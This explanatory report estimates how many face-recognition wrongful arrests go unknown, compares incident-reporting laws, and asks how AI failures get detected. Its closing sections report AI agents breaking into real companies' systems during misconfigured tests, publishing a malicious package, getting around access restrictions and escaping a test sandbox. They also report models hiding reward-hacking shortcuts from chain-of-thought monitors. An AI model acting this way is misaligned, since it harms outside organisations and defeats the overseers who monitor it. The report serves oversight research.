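The method fails here because it assumes that being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other, when it clearly does. Both organizations follow the news, and six of the cases had been public for more than a year when the Post made its count. The Post then reported Gatlin's arrest for the first time, and his name is now on the ACLU's list.

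Suppose, for example, that police wrongly arrested 200 people and the press covered 25 of them. Two organizations compile lists from press coverage, and each finds 80 percent of the covered cases, or 20 people. If they search independently, about 16 names will be on both lists. The formula then gives 20 × 20 ÷ 16 = 25, which is the correct number of cases in the news but excludes the other 175. Adding a third list drawn from the news would not help.

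A useful second list would come from a different source, such as defense lawyers' files. New York's Legal Aid Society says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years. If only one of the seven, the arrest of Trevis Williams, is among the 17 cases in the national count, and the same ratio holds across the country, the total would be about 119.

That figure is very uncertain. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for a share of one case in seven runs from 0.4 to 58 percent, which puts the total between about 29 and 4,700. Six of Legal Aid's cases have had no public scrutiny, and New York may be unusual. The comparison still shows that a source independent of the news can give an estimate roughly ten times higher. Even 119 would include only people whose lawyers knew that they were innocent and that police had used facial recognition.

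### Multiplying the chances of becoming known

Another approach follows a wrongly arrested person through three steps. First someone must clear them, then they must learn about the software, and then the case must become public. Dividing the known cases by the chance of getting through all three gives the total:

total ≈ 17 ÷ (chance of being cleared × chance of learning of the software, if cleared × chance of becoming public, if both)

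Nobody has measured these chances for people wrongly arrested after a face search. The inputs below are illustrative.

| Scenario | Cleared | Learns of the software | Becomes public | Share of cases known | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 85 |
| Middle | 50% | 20% | 30% | 3% | about 570 |
| Pessimistic | 30% | 6.25% | 10% | 0.19% | about 9,100 |

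The highest total is more than 100 times the lowest, even though no single input varies by more than a factor of eight. Chance adds much less uncertainty than the inputs do. If 3 percent of cases become known, then allowing for chance alone, 17 known cases are compatible with totals from about 330 to 910. As long as the inputs are guesses, better statistics cannot narrow the range much.

There is some evidence for two of the inputs. The 6.25 percent comes from Miami, where only about one in 16 people arrested after a face search were told about it. Using that figure in the optimistic scenario, and changing nothing else, raises the total from 85 to 680. But 6.25 percent is probably too low here, because it covers everyone arrested in those investigations, and a person with a lawyer good enough to get the charges dropped is more likely than most to find out about the search. Legal Aid's seven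 cases are relevant to the last step, since the lawyers already knew about the software in all of them. One in seven is 14 percent, which is closer to the pessimistic value than to the optimistic one.

The first input is the least certain. To measure it, someone would have to find innocent people whom the courts never cleared.

A total of 9,100 seems too high. It would mean about three wrongful arrests for each of the 3,100 US police departments that Clearview AI counts as users, and many of those departments are small and probably make few arrests from face searches. But other companies also supply the police, and several states run their own systems, so the figure is still possible. A total in the hundreds requires less extreme assumptions, as does a total of 85 if people who are cleared usually find out how police identified them.

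The Washington Post called the number of such arrests "impossible to know" because police and prosecutors rarely disclose their use of the software. The calculations can't give an exact number, but they do support the conclusion that 17 is very unlikely to be close to the total. It would be close only if nearly every innocent person got through all three steps. If the chance of getting through each step were 90 percent, 27 percent of cases would still be missing.

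### Few known errors among many searches

Defenders of police face recognition can accept that some cases are missing and still argue that errors are rare. James Craig, Detroit's police chief when officers arrested Robert Williams, blamed the detective for "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work", according to the ACLU. Police also credit the technology with solving many difficult cases, including identifying people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Investigators in the Capitol cases then collected phone location data and other evidence.

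The Pinellas County sheriff's face search system in Florida handles more than 8,000 searches a month, according to the ACLU of Florida, or about 192,000 over 2024 and 2025. The ACLU has publicly linked two wrongful arrests from those years to the system, Dillon's and one other, though Dillon's lawyers later stopped naming the system in his lawsuit. Two wrongful arrests would be one per 96,000 searches, an excellent record if there were no others.

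But most searches don't lead to an arrest, so most could not have produced a wrongful one. In Miami, 2,500 searches belonged to investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, or about seven arrests per 100 searches. If the Pinellas system had the same ratio, its 192,000 searches would have led to about 14,300 arrests, and the known error rate would be one in 7,100 arrests. The two systems may differ a lot, since officers also use face searches for tasks such as checking the identity of someone they have stopped.

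The count of two known errors also needs adjusting for errors that never came to light. The shares from the three scenarios give a rate of one wrongful arrest in about 1,400, one in 210 or one in 13. The two known cases are therefore compatible with about 5, about 33 or more than 500 wrongful arrests a year across the system.

Police could find out how many cases are missing by checking how their own cases turned out, but they seldom do. At least 196 agencies had access to the Pinellas system in 2022, and its training materials let the person running a search decide whether a candidate is a match. The sheriff's office could learn about a mistake only if one of those agencies reported it or the case made the news. Detroit is an exception, but the results of its audit of past cases are not public.

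Laboratory results cannot replace the missing case data. Katie Kinsey of the Policing Project at New York University told the Washington Post that nobody has independently tested the technology as police typically use it, with poor surveillance images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates. A low number of known errors is weak evidence of a low error rate, because few errors would be known even if the rate were high.

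Defenders of the software have a better argument when they compare it with other ways of finding suspects. The Post noted that the National Registry of Exonerations, which tracks wrongful convictions in the United States, has recorded 986 exonerations since 1989 that involved a mistaken witness. Those people had been convicted, while most of the known face search cases collapsed before trial. If officers stopped using the software and relied more on witnesses' memories, they might arrest more innocent people. Nobody can say whether they would, because police do not record how often either method leads them to the wrong person. The two methods are also hard to separate, because in many of the known face search cases a witness made the same mistake as the software.

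## Mandatory reporting: what crash data and AI incident laws add

Police rarely have to report wrongful arrests or count their face searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate. Companies that make or run driverless cars in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government since 2021. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have since written reporting requirements for AI systems, but most of these would not cover an arrest like Robert Williams's.

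### Crashes per million miles

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, names the companies that must report crashes, of which there were 106 in May 2026, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They must report a crash if the vehicle's automated system was on at the time or in the 30 seconds before. The report is due within five days if the crash killed someone, sent someone to a hospital, hit a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an air bag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Reports on many crashes that only damaged property are due by the middle of the next month. NHTSA publishes the data monthly but leaves out personal details and some business information.

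Mengesha and colleagues took from this data 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Anyone who saw only these counts might conclude that driverless cars were becoming more dangerous. But the cars also drove more than three times as far, by the same paper's estimate, so the crash rate fell by about 42 percent:

2024: 537 crashes ÷ 57 million miles ≈ 9.4 per million miles

2025: 1,021 crashes ÷ 187 million miles ≈ 5.5 per million miles

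(The paper gives the second rate as 5.4.)

The mileage is the weak point because companies do not have to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the totals from other sources. An industry association estimated that driverless cars had covered a total of 70 million miles by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. For the rest of 2025, the researchers relied on announcements from Waymo, the largest operator, which suggest that its cars had driven about 170 million miles by December. To scale this up to the whole industry, they averaged Waymo's share of miles driven as of May 2025 (around 49 percent) and its share of crash reports (68 percent). This gave an industry total of roughly 300 million miles, from which they subtracted the miles driven before 2025.

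Waymo's share of crashes is a good estimate of its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as everyone else's. With the 49 percent figure alone, the estimate for 2025 is about 234 million driverless miles and 4.4 crashes per million miles. With the 68 percent figure alone, it is about 137 million miles and 7.5 crashes per million miles. Both rates are below the 2024 rate.

The crash counts are also hard to compare over time, because the agency narrowed its reporting rules on June 16, 2025. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* no longer counts many crashes with minor damage, and it generally no longer requires two companies to report the same crash. This change probably explains some of the improvement. If the cars drove only 137 million miles in 2025 and the new rules removed about 270 crashes from the count, the crash rate did not fall at all. Both would have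 to be true, so a real fall is still more likely. But Mengesha and colleagues estimated a 91 percent chance that the cars drove more while crashing less per mile. That looks too high, because they treated the crash counts as accurate to within about 10 percent.

Even so, the highest of these rates for 2025 is only 1.7 times the lowest, while the estimates of the total number of wrongful arrests after face searches differed by a factor of more than 100.

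In 2026 NHTSA declined to start collecting mileage. It said the crash reports were meant as an early warning of defects, not for comparing companies. The reports can provide that warning without the mileage needed to calculate crash rates. In May 2026 the agency opened an investigation into Avride after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. One of the crashes caused a minor injury. In August, Avride recalled 223 vehicles because their software could change lanes without yielding. Few of these crashes would have made the news individually, but together they revealed a fault. NHTSA also follows news reports and complaints, so the mandatory reports may not be the only reason the fault was found.

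### Who notices the failure first

A company that runs driverless cars usually learns of a crash quickly, because the cars record and transmit a lot of data. NHTSA warns that its crash data is less complete for driver assistance systems, which steer and control speed but leave a human in charge. Customers own most of those cars, and the manufacturer may not hear about a crash unless the owner reports it. A manufacturer whose cars transmit more data may therefore report more crashes than a competitor even if its cars are just as safe.

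A company that sells face recognition to police is usually less able than those manufacturers to learn when its product has contributed to harm. It may see that a department ran a search, but not that an officer then arrested someone. A person who is wrongly arrested is unlikely to complain to the company, since he may not know its name or that police used its software. The police know about the search and the arrest, and prosecutors know that the case collapsed. If only the software's maker has to report, and only what it happens to learn, the regulator will hear about few wrongful arrests.

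The crash rules partly solve this problem by defining when a company has "notice" of a crash. NHTSA counts information from any source, including news reports and lawsuits, and the company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the claim. Under a similar rule, the supplier of Detroit's software would have had to report Robert Williams's arrest within days of reading about it in June 2020. That would have added the arrest to an official count, but the public already knew about it by then. To reveal such cases earlier, a law would have to impose requirements on the police.

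### What the AI laws require

The table compares the crash rules with the four main reporting duties for AI.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom and how fast | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order, since 2021 | Named carmakers and operators | NHTSA, within 5 days or by the middle of the next month | Individual crashes, with some details removed |
| EU AI Act, Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | National authorities, within 2, 10 or 15 days | No duty to publish |
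| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | EU AI Office, without undue delay | No duty to publish |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | State emergency services office, within 15 days | Anonymized yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | An office in the state's financial regulator, within 72 hours | Anonymized yearly summary from 2028 |

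Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report "serious incidents". A provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, and high-risk systems include software for identifying people by their faces. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), one purpose of reporting is to let authorities spot harmful patterns early. According to AI CERTs, a certification company, providers have two days to report widespread infringements or a failure of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious harm.

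The duty was scheduled to start in August 2026. In July the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that postponed the rules on high-risk systems to fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The National Law Review gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as face recognition, and the second to AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until the rules defining them take effect.

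A separate rule, Article 55, already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind leading chatbots, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reports and Article 73 reports go to different parts of the EU system, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier models", which New York defines as general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York allows 72 hours, starting when the developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education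 (RAISE) Act*. This makes it harder for a developer to gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Both states require a warning within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The first yearly summary under California's law is due the same day. Both laws exempt the individual reports from public records requests. California's summary will not reveal which models caused the incidents, CalMatters (2025) reported, so it will not alert those models' users to problems.

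As of May 2026 no other jurisdiction required AI-specific incident reports, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

### A wrongful arrest under each law

If police in Germany arrested an innocent man in 2028 the way Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, Article 73 would be the only one of the AI duties that might apply.

The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The word "indirectly" helps the definition cover wrongful arrests, because an officer always acts on the search result before the arrest happens. But the provider could argue that nothing malfunctioned, since the software returned the closest faces it could find, as intended. Detroit's police chief said much the same after Porcha Woodruff's arrest.

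Article 26 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, provides the stronger argument for reporting. It forbids police to make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face search of recorded images. If German police arrested the man on the match alone, they broke an obligation that protects his rights, and the arrest would probably count as a serious incident. If a witness had also picked him from a lineup, the answer would be less clear, because it would depend on whether the witness's pick counts as separate evidence. That question also mattered in Woodruff's lawsuit against a Detroit officer.

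Article 26 also requires an organization that uses a high-risk system to immediately tell the provider, and then the authorities, when it identifies a serious incident. But the Act exempts "sensitive operational data" held by police from this duty, so a police force could leave out details of the search. The force also has to recognize its own mistake before it can report it.

The same article also requires police to document each use of such a system in the case file and send the authorities a yearly report on their use. This duty may do more to expose wrongful arrests. The yearly reports could supply the number of searches, which nobody has for the United States. An entry in the file would also make it harder to refer to the software only as "a credible source", as a Louisiana detective did in Randal Quran Reid's case.

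California and New York would not require a report of a wrongful arrest. The software that police use for face searches is not a frontier model, because its developer trained it for a single task, and the harm is too small. Under New York's law, a critical safety incident generally involves a death, a bodily injury, or a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. A catastrophe requires more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify, even if it hurts no one. California's definition is nearly identical. The 17 known wrongful arrests would not meet the threshold for a catastrophe even if a frontier model had caused them all in a single incident.

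Article 55 would not apply either, because software built only to compare faces is not a general-purpose model. An incident law can therefore set strict deadlines and still cover none of the known cases.

Mengesha and colleagues could not tell whether these arrests were becoming more common, and they suggest a targeted disclosure mandate as one way to find out.

### Telling the person who was arrested

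A law can also require police or prosecutors to tell the defendant about the search. Since the New Jersey Supreme Court's 2026 decision in Tybear Miles's case, defendants there can generally find out which face recognition tools police used and how. A Colorado law has required disclosure since 2022. The search itself triggers these rules, so they apply even if no one admits an error. Defendants can also use the information to challenge the evidence while the case is still open.

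A report to a regulator usually comes too late to help the person it concerns, but it can help others because the regulator can compare arrests from different cities and notice when the same software or careless practice keeps appearing. A defendant whose case collapses may just want to go home, and no one can count his case unless he tells someone.

The middle scenario from the earlier estimate shows how much each duty could change. It multiplies the guessed chances that an innocent person is cleared, learns about the software and has the case become public. Out of 100 wrongful arrests, 3 would become known:

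100 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 3

If everyone arrested after a face search learned about the search, the number of publicly known cases would rise from 3 to 15. If police instead had to publish an anonymous report each time such a case ended without a conviction, it would rise to 50. If those reports were confidential, the regulator would know about the 50 cases, but the public would still know about only 3. None of these duties would reveal the other 50 cases, in which the innocent person pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

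### Which of the known cases would have come out sooner

None of the AI laws would have exposed any of the 17 cases, since the arrests all happened in the United States and the two state laws would not cover them. If US police had been required to publish a report within 15 days whenever a case that began with a face search was dropped, Michael Oliver's arrest could have become public almost a year earlier. Christopher Gatlin's could have become public about ten months earlier, Robert Williams's and Porcha Woodruff's about five, and Angela Lipps's about three. Jalil Richardson's case became public about a week after prosecutors dropped it, so a report would not have exposed it sooner.

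The report on Oliver might have helped Robert Williams most. If it had come out soon after Oliver's case ended in 2019, someone might have asked the department to review its other warrants based on face searches. Those included the warrant for Williams, which police did not act on until January 2020.

A reporting rule could have made the most difference in Kimberlee Williams's case, but that depends on how the rule is written. Montgomery County police had known since March 2020 that her name came from face recognition, and prosecutors there dropped her case in October 2021. A report when they dropped it would have come four and a half years before the ACLU made the search public. It might also have alerted the other two counties, which did not drop their charges until December. To cover her case, the rule would need to apply whenever police know that face recognition produced the name, whoever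 ran the search.

Notice to defendants would have helped a partly different group. Oliver would have learned about the search while his case was open, and so would Kimberlee Williams, at least in the county where police knew about it. Reid would have found out from the paperwork instead of from his lawyers. In Javier Lorenzano-Nunez's case, it would have been easier to spot that the grand jury had not heard about the software. But notice alone would not have freed Gatlin, whose lawyer already knew about the search from the police report.

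Prosecutors dropped Robert Williams's case two weeks after his arrest, probably before ordinary court disclosure would have reached his lawyer. Even with a duty to disclose before trial, he might never have learned of the search if he had not seen the report during his interrogation. Notice at the first court hearing would have reached him the day after his arrest.

Neither duty would necessarily have covered Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed after running a facial recognition search on the wrong man in a bank video. The match itself was correct, so the duty would have to include collapsed cases as well as false matches to cover him. A report or a notice could also help settle LaDonna Crutchfield's dispute with Detroit police, because the department would have had to state whether it ran a search.

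### Objections to mandatory reporting

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, told NHTSA in 2026 that the burden of crash reporting is broad because companies must analyze every crash that might be reportable. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year in total, or about 175 hours per company. It had cut the total from 31,319 hours by narrowing the rules. The two hours cover compiling and submitting a report, so the carmakers may be right that finding the reportable crashes takes longer.

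Reporting would probably be a small burden for police. In Miami, investigations that used face searches led to about 47 arrests a year. Even if the department had to report every one of these arrests, not only the mistaken ones, at two hours each the reports would take around 93 hours a year, a little over two weeks of one employee's time. A department with poor records would need more time, but its own policy often already requires that work.

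Mandatory rules can also produce so many trivial reports that regulators overlook the serious ones. NHTSA dropped many minor collisions from the latest version of its reporting requirements because reports of them rarely gave investigators useful information. It also refused to require reports of near misses, saying they would add to the reporting burden. In face searches, a near miss would be a false match that an officer caught before making an arrest. Reports of these would be valuable because they would show how often human checks work. Requiring a full report on each one would be excessive, but police could report a yearly total.

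Carmakers also object that crash counts mislead the public when published without mileage or the number of vehicles. The objection is fair, as the rise from 537 to 1,021 crashes shows, but the remedy is to collect the missing numbers, which the companies that run driverless fleets have. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* calls mandatory incident reporting essential to the agency's work.

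Liability is a harder problem, because a person who sues can use a report as evidence. A police department therefore has a reason to blame a wrongful arrest on an officer's mistake, which is often partly true, and to conclude that there was no AI failure to report. Under the crash rules, a company must report an alleged crash even if it disputes what happened, so filing a report is not an admission of fault. NHTSA chose an objective definition of a crash to limit judgment calls. An equivalent rule for face searches would require police to report any arrest that followed a search and ended without a conviction. This would include guilty people whose cases failed for other reasons, but police could not avoid reporting by deciding that the software had worked properly.

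New York deals with liability differently. Only the attorney general can sue over a violation of the RAISE Act, so a person hurt by an unreported failure cannot sue under the act. Penalties are limited to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a developer may argue that someone else caused the harm. These limits may make developers less afraid to report.

Companies want confidentiality to protect trade secrets, and secrecy sometimes serves the public too, since a report on how someone stole a frontier model could help others steal one. That is a reasonable argument for withholding details, but California and New York exempt the whole report from disclosure. NHTSA lets companies ask for confidentiality in only three of the fields it publishes: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating under the conditions it was designed for, and the written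 description of the crash. Reports on wrongful arrests would mainly need to protect the person arrested, and leaving out the name would usually do that.

Some commenters on the crash rules wanted independent verification of every report. NHTSA replied that this would delay the reports, which it wants while the evidence is fresh. Instead, it compares the reports with police reports, complaints and news stories. A regulator could similarly check police departments' reports against court records of dismissed cases, but this would work only if the case file mentioned the face search.

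## What carries over to more capable AI systems

The known wrongful arrests came to light under similar conditions. The person in custody knew that police were wrong, and usually some outside evidence, such as a tattoo or a time sheet, proved it to people who had no reason to take a suspect's word. Someone also learned that police had used facial recognition software, and a record survived that a lawyer or reporter could use.

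Someone wrongfully arrested knows that he is innocent, even if he pleads guilty and the mistake never becomes public. People harmed by other AI systems may never notice anything wrong, and then nobody has a reason to investigate.

Losing the records of an AI failure does more lasting damage than not knowing about it, because people can still discover the failure later if the records survive. Years after Kimberlee Williams's arrest, the ACLU could expose the face search behind it because a bank investigator's memo had survived. If police had thrown the memo away, later publicity could not have recovered it.

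The table gives a rough judgment of whether the same conditions hold for three other uses of AI.

| Condition | Chatbot giving advice | Decision on a job or benefit | Agent working inside a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmed person knows the output is wrong | Often not | For benefits, often; for jobs, rarely | Rarely |
| An outside fact proves it | Sometimes, after the harm | For benefits, often; for jobs, rarely | Often, if someone checks |
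| Someone knows that software was used | Yes | Often not | Yes inside the company, rarely outside |
| A record survives | Usually, with the user or the company | Usually, with the employer or agency | Usually, with the company |
| Someone is able to act | If the harm is severe | Rarely for one person alone | Mainly the company itself |

### A chatbot that gives harmful advice

People usually ask a chatbot for advice because they do not know the answer, so they are poorly placed to notice a wrong one. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who had replaced the salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He went to the hospital because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. The doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, but they never saw his conversation and could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked it a similar question,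 its answer mentioned bromide, which makes his account plausible but does not prove it. If the bromide had only given him headaches, probably nobody would have connected them with a chatbot.

When the harm is severe, relatives may find the evidence. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, that August. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. The parents could read the conversations without requesting them from anyone, whereas Robert Williams's defense lawyer requested records from three public offices and was still waiting months later.

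Testers can also find harmful answers before anyone acts on them. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six described individual people, and three reported safety tests that produced such responses. Tests don't measure how many real users got the same answer, but the company might be able to find out by checking its own logs.

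### A decision on a job or a benefit

Robert Williams knew the facial recognition match was wrong because he was not the man in the Detroit store. A rejected job applicant may not know what the correct decision would have been, because whether they deserved an interview depends partly on who else applied, which only the employer knows.

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used software from Workday, a large supplier of personnel systems, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no person had read the application. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let him pursue his claim of age discrimination on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Workday denies the claim, and the ruling did not decide whether he is right. A single rejection would have given him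 almost no evidence of discrimination, and few people apply often enough to see a pattern.

Errors about benefits are easier to prove, because the law sets out who qualifies. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used an automated system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud. When the state later reviewed more than 22,000 accusations that the system had made without human involvement, it found that about 93 percent were wrong. The wrongly accused knew they had not cheated, and some had pay records to prove it. But each case on its own looked like a dispute over one claim, and reviewing the cases together showed how often the system was wrong.

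### An agent doing long tasks

An agent is an AI system that carries out a long task by itself, for example by running commands and visiting websites. Some of the best-documented agent failures of 2026 happened in tests rather than ordinary office work, but they show how a company can find out what its agents have done.

In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which versions of Claude had broken into other organizations' computers. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to get secret information from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but someone had misconfigured the test and left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public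 repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a sealed test environment prompted Anthropic's search. The first news story about a wrongful arrest in Detroit probably helped bring Michael Oliver's case to light in much the same way.

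Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, and reported three incidents on July 30. A fourth incident, which happened in January, turned up in August in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. It took about eight months to become public, compared with a median of 11 months for the arrests, even though the evidence had been in the transcripts from the start.

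Most of the arrested people eventually learned that facial recognition had played a part in their arrest, but the organizations that the models attacked had no comparable information. A company may notice that an intruder has deleted its records, but it has no reason to suspect that the intruder was an AI model taking a test.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases. Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and it worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. An official who receives a form will rarely wonder whether a model sent it. Anthropic says that the effects were minimal and that it notified each agency. It withheld the organizations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses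 in their systems. That is reasonable, but it means outsiders must rely on Anthropic's account of how much harm there was.

In ordinary office work, an AI failure may have no outside victim. Suppose an agent leaves a bad quarter out of a sales forecast. The manager who reads the forecast doesn't know it is wrong, and customers never hear about it. The omission may appear in the log, but someone in the company has to want to find the error and read the log.

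### Why detection could become easier

Police often kept no usable record of a face search, but an AI company can log every conversation and every command an agent runs, and have models read the logs. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its look-back audit to about 481 million transcripts, which would take one person about 4,000 working years to read at one minute each. Software first searched the transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that had them. The audit found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious.

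Models can also check conversations as they happen. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude rate a conversation right after each response. The rating records whether the user asked for something potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger monitor considered potentially harmful and 94 percent of the most urgent ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. Since June 2026, it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed.

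The 78 percent measures agreement with another monitor, so it doesn't account for harmful conversations that both monitors miss. A false-positive rate of 1 percent also produces many false alarms when harm is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, a million conversations would include 1,000 harmful ones, and the method would flag 780 of them. It would also flag about 9,990 harmless ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. A "93% match" in a search of millions of photos is misleading for the same reason. The method's urgency ratings help because people can review the worst cases first.

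People still have to take the warnings seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training exercises as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use too long. Frequent false alarms would make such dismissals more likely.

The method also looks for users who ask for something harmful. The man who ate bromide apparently wanted only to cut down on salt, so a misuse monitor might well not have flagged his conversation. Catching bad advice requires a monitor that can detect when the chatbot's answer is wrong, which is harder.

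Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. It has since extended monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. In tests, a new monitor now blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic's new blocking monitors reliably caught the kinds of behavior seen in the incidents when it tested them. That is encouraging, but the developers already knew what to look for, just as the lawyers who negotiated Detroit's look-back audit knew about that city's three wrongful arrests.

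### Why a system's own account can mislead

The judge who signed the warrant for Robert Dillon's arrest could consider only what the officer had put in the application. A monitor that reads a model's explanation of its own work has a similar weakness.

Many current models write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer or act. During training, they sometimes find ways to earn a high score without doing the task properly, and they often mention these shortcuts in their reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the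 solutions became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the signs in its solutions, 126 at the end:

Start: 100 shortcuts, 89 mentioned and 11 unmentioned

End: 126 shortcuts, 80 mentioned and 46 unmentioned

Someone who counted only the mentioned shortcuts would report a fall of about 10 percent, and someone who searched for telltale words would report a fall of 61 percent, while the unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled.

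In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the scoring system, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, though the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can make this mistake without noticing. Anthropic also found that some of its training runs had scored the chain of thought by accident, and in April 2026 it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month to fix this and other faults.

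A model's reasoning can be misleading even without such a penalty. Claude Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation while it attacked real systems. In July, Anthropic accepted this and said the models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased toward that belief despite considerable evidence that the targets were real, and it regretted basing such strong claims only on what Claude said. It found no sign that Claude had tried to hide its actions, all of which were in the log.

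The mistake also affected automated monitors. After the incidents, Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the Mythos 5 one, because they accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. This check failed for the same reason as a witness who picks the software's look-alike, since both relied on the misleading evidence behind the original error.

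Researchers are therefore trying to read a model's internal activity directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe this activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. A more accurate reconstruction means the description contains more information about the activity. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training does not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods.

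In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. His team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. He says they are becoming more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) also warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

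Logs of what an agent did may become more complete while the agent's reasoning becomes less useful for explaining why it did it. An unauthorized login would still show up in the log, but a forecast that leaves out a bad quarter would be harder to catch, because catching it would require knowing what the forecast should have contained.

### Where the comparison with face search breaks down

A face search performs one narrow task. Each wrongful arrest has an identifiable victim, but some AI failures harm people whom nobody could identify even with every record available.

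Suppose hiring software lowers older applicants' chance of an interview from 10 percent to 9 percent. Among 10,000 older applicants, about 100 would lose an interview because of it, but nobody could tell which 100, so waiting for victims to come forward, which is how most of the known arrests came to light, would not work. Comparing them with 10,000 similar younger applicants would probably reveal the difference. With only 1,000 people in each group, a gap of one percentage point could easily be chance. A single employer might therefore be unable to detect a bias that its software supplier could find using data from many employers.

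Testing is also less informative when a system can recognize a test. Face recognition software gives the same photos the same score whether a laboratory or a detective submits them, but a language model that behaves well because it has recognized a test may behave differently in use. Developers therefore need to monitor these models after deployment, even if their tests are thorough.

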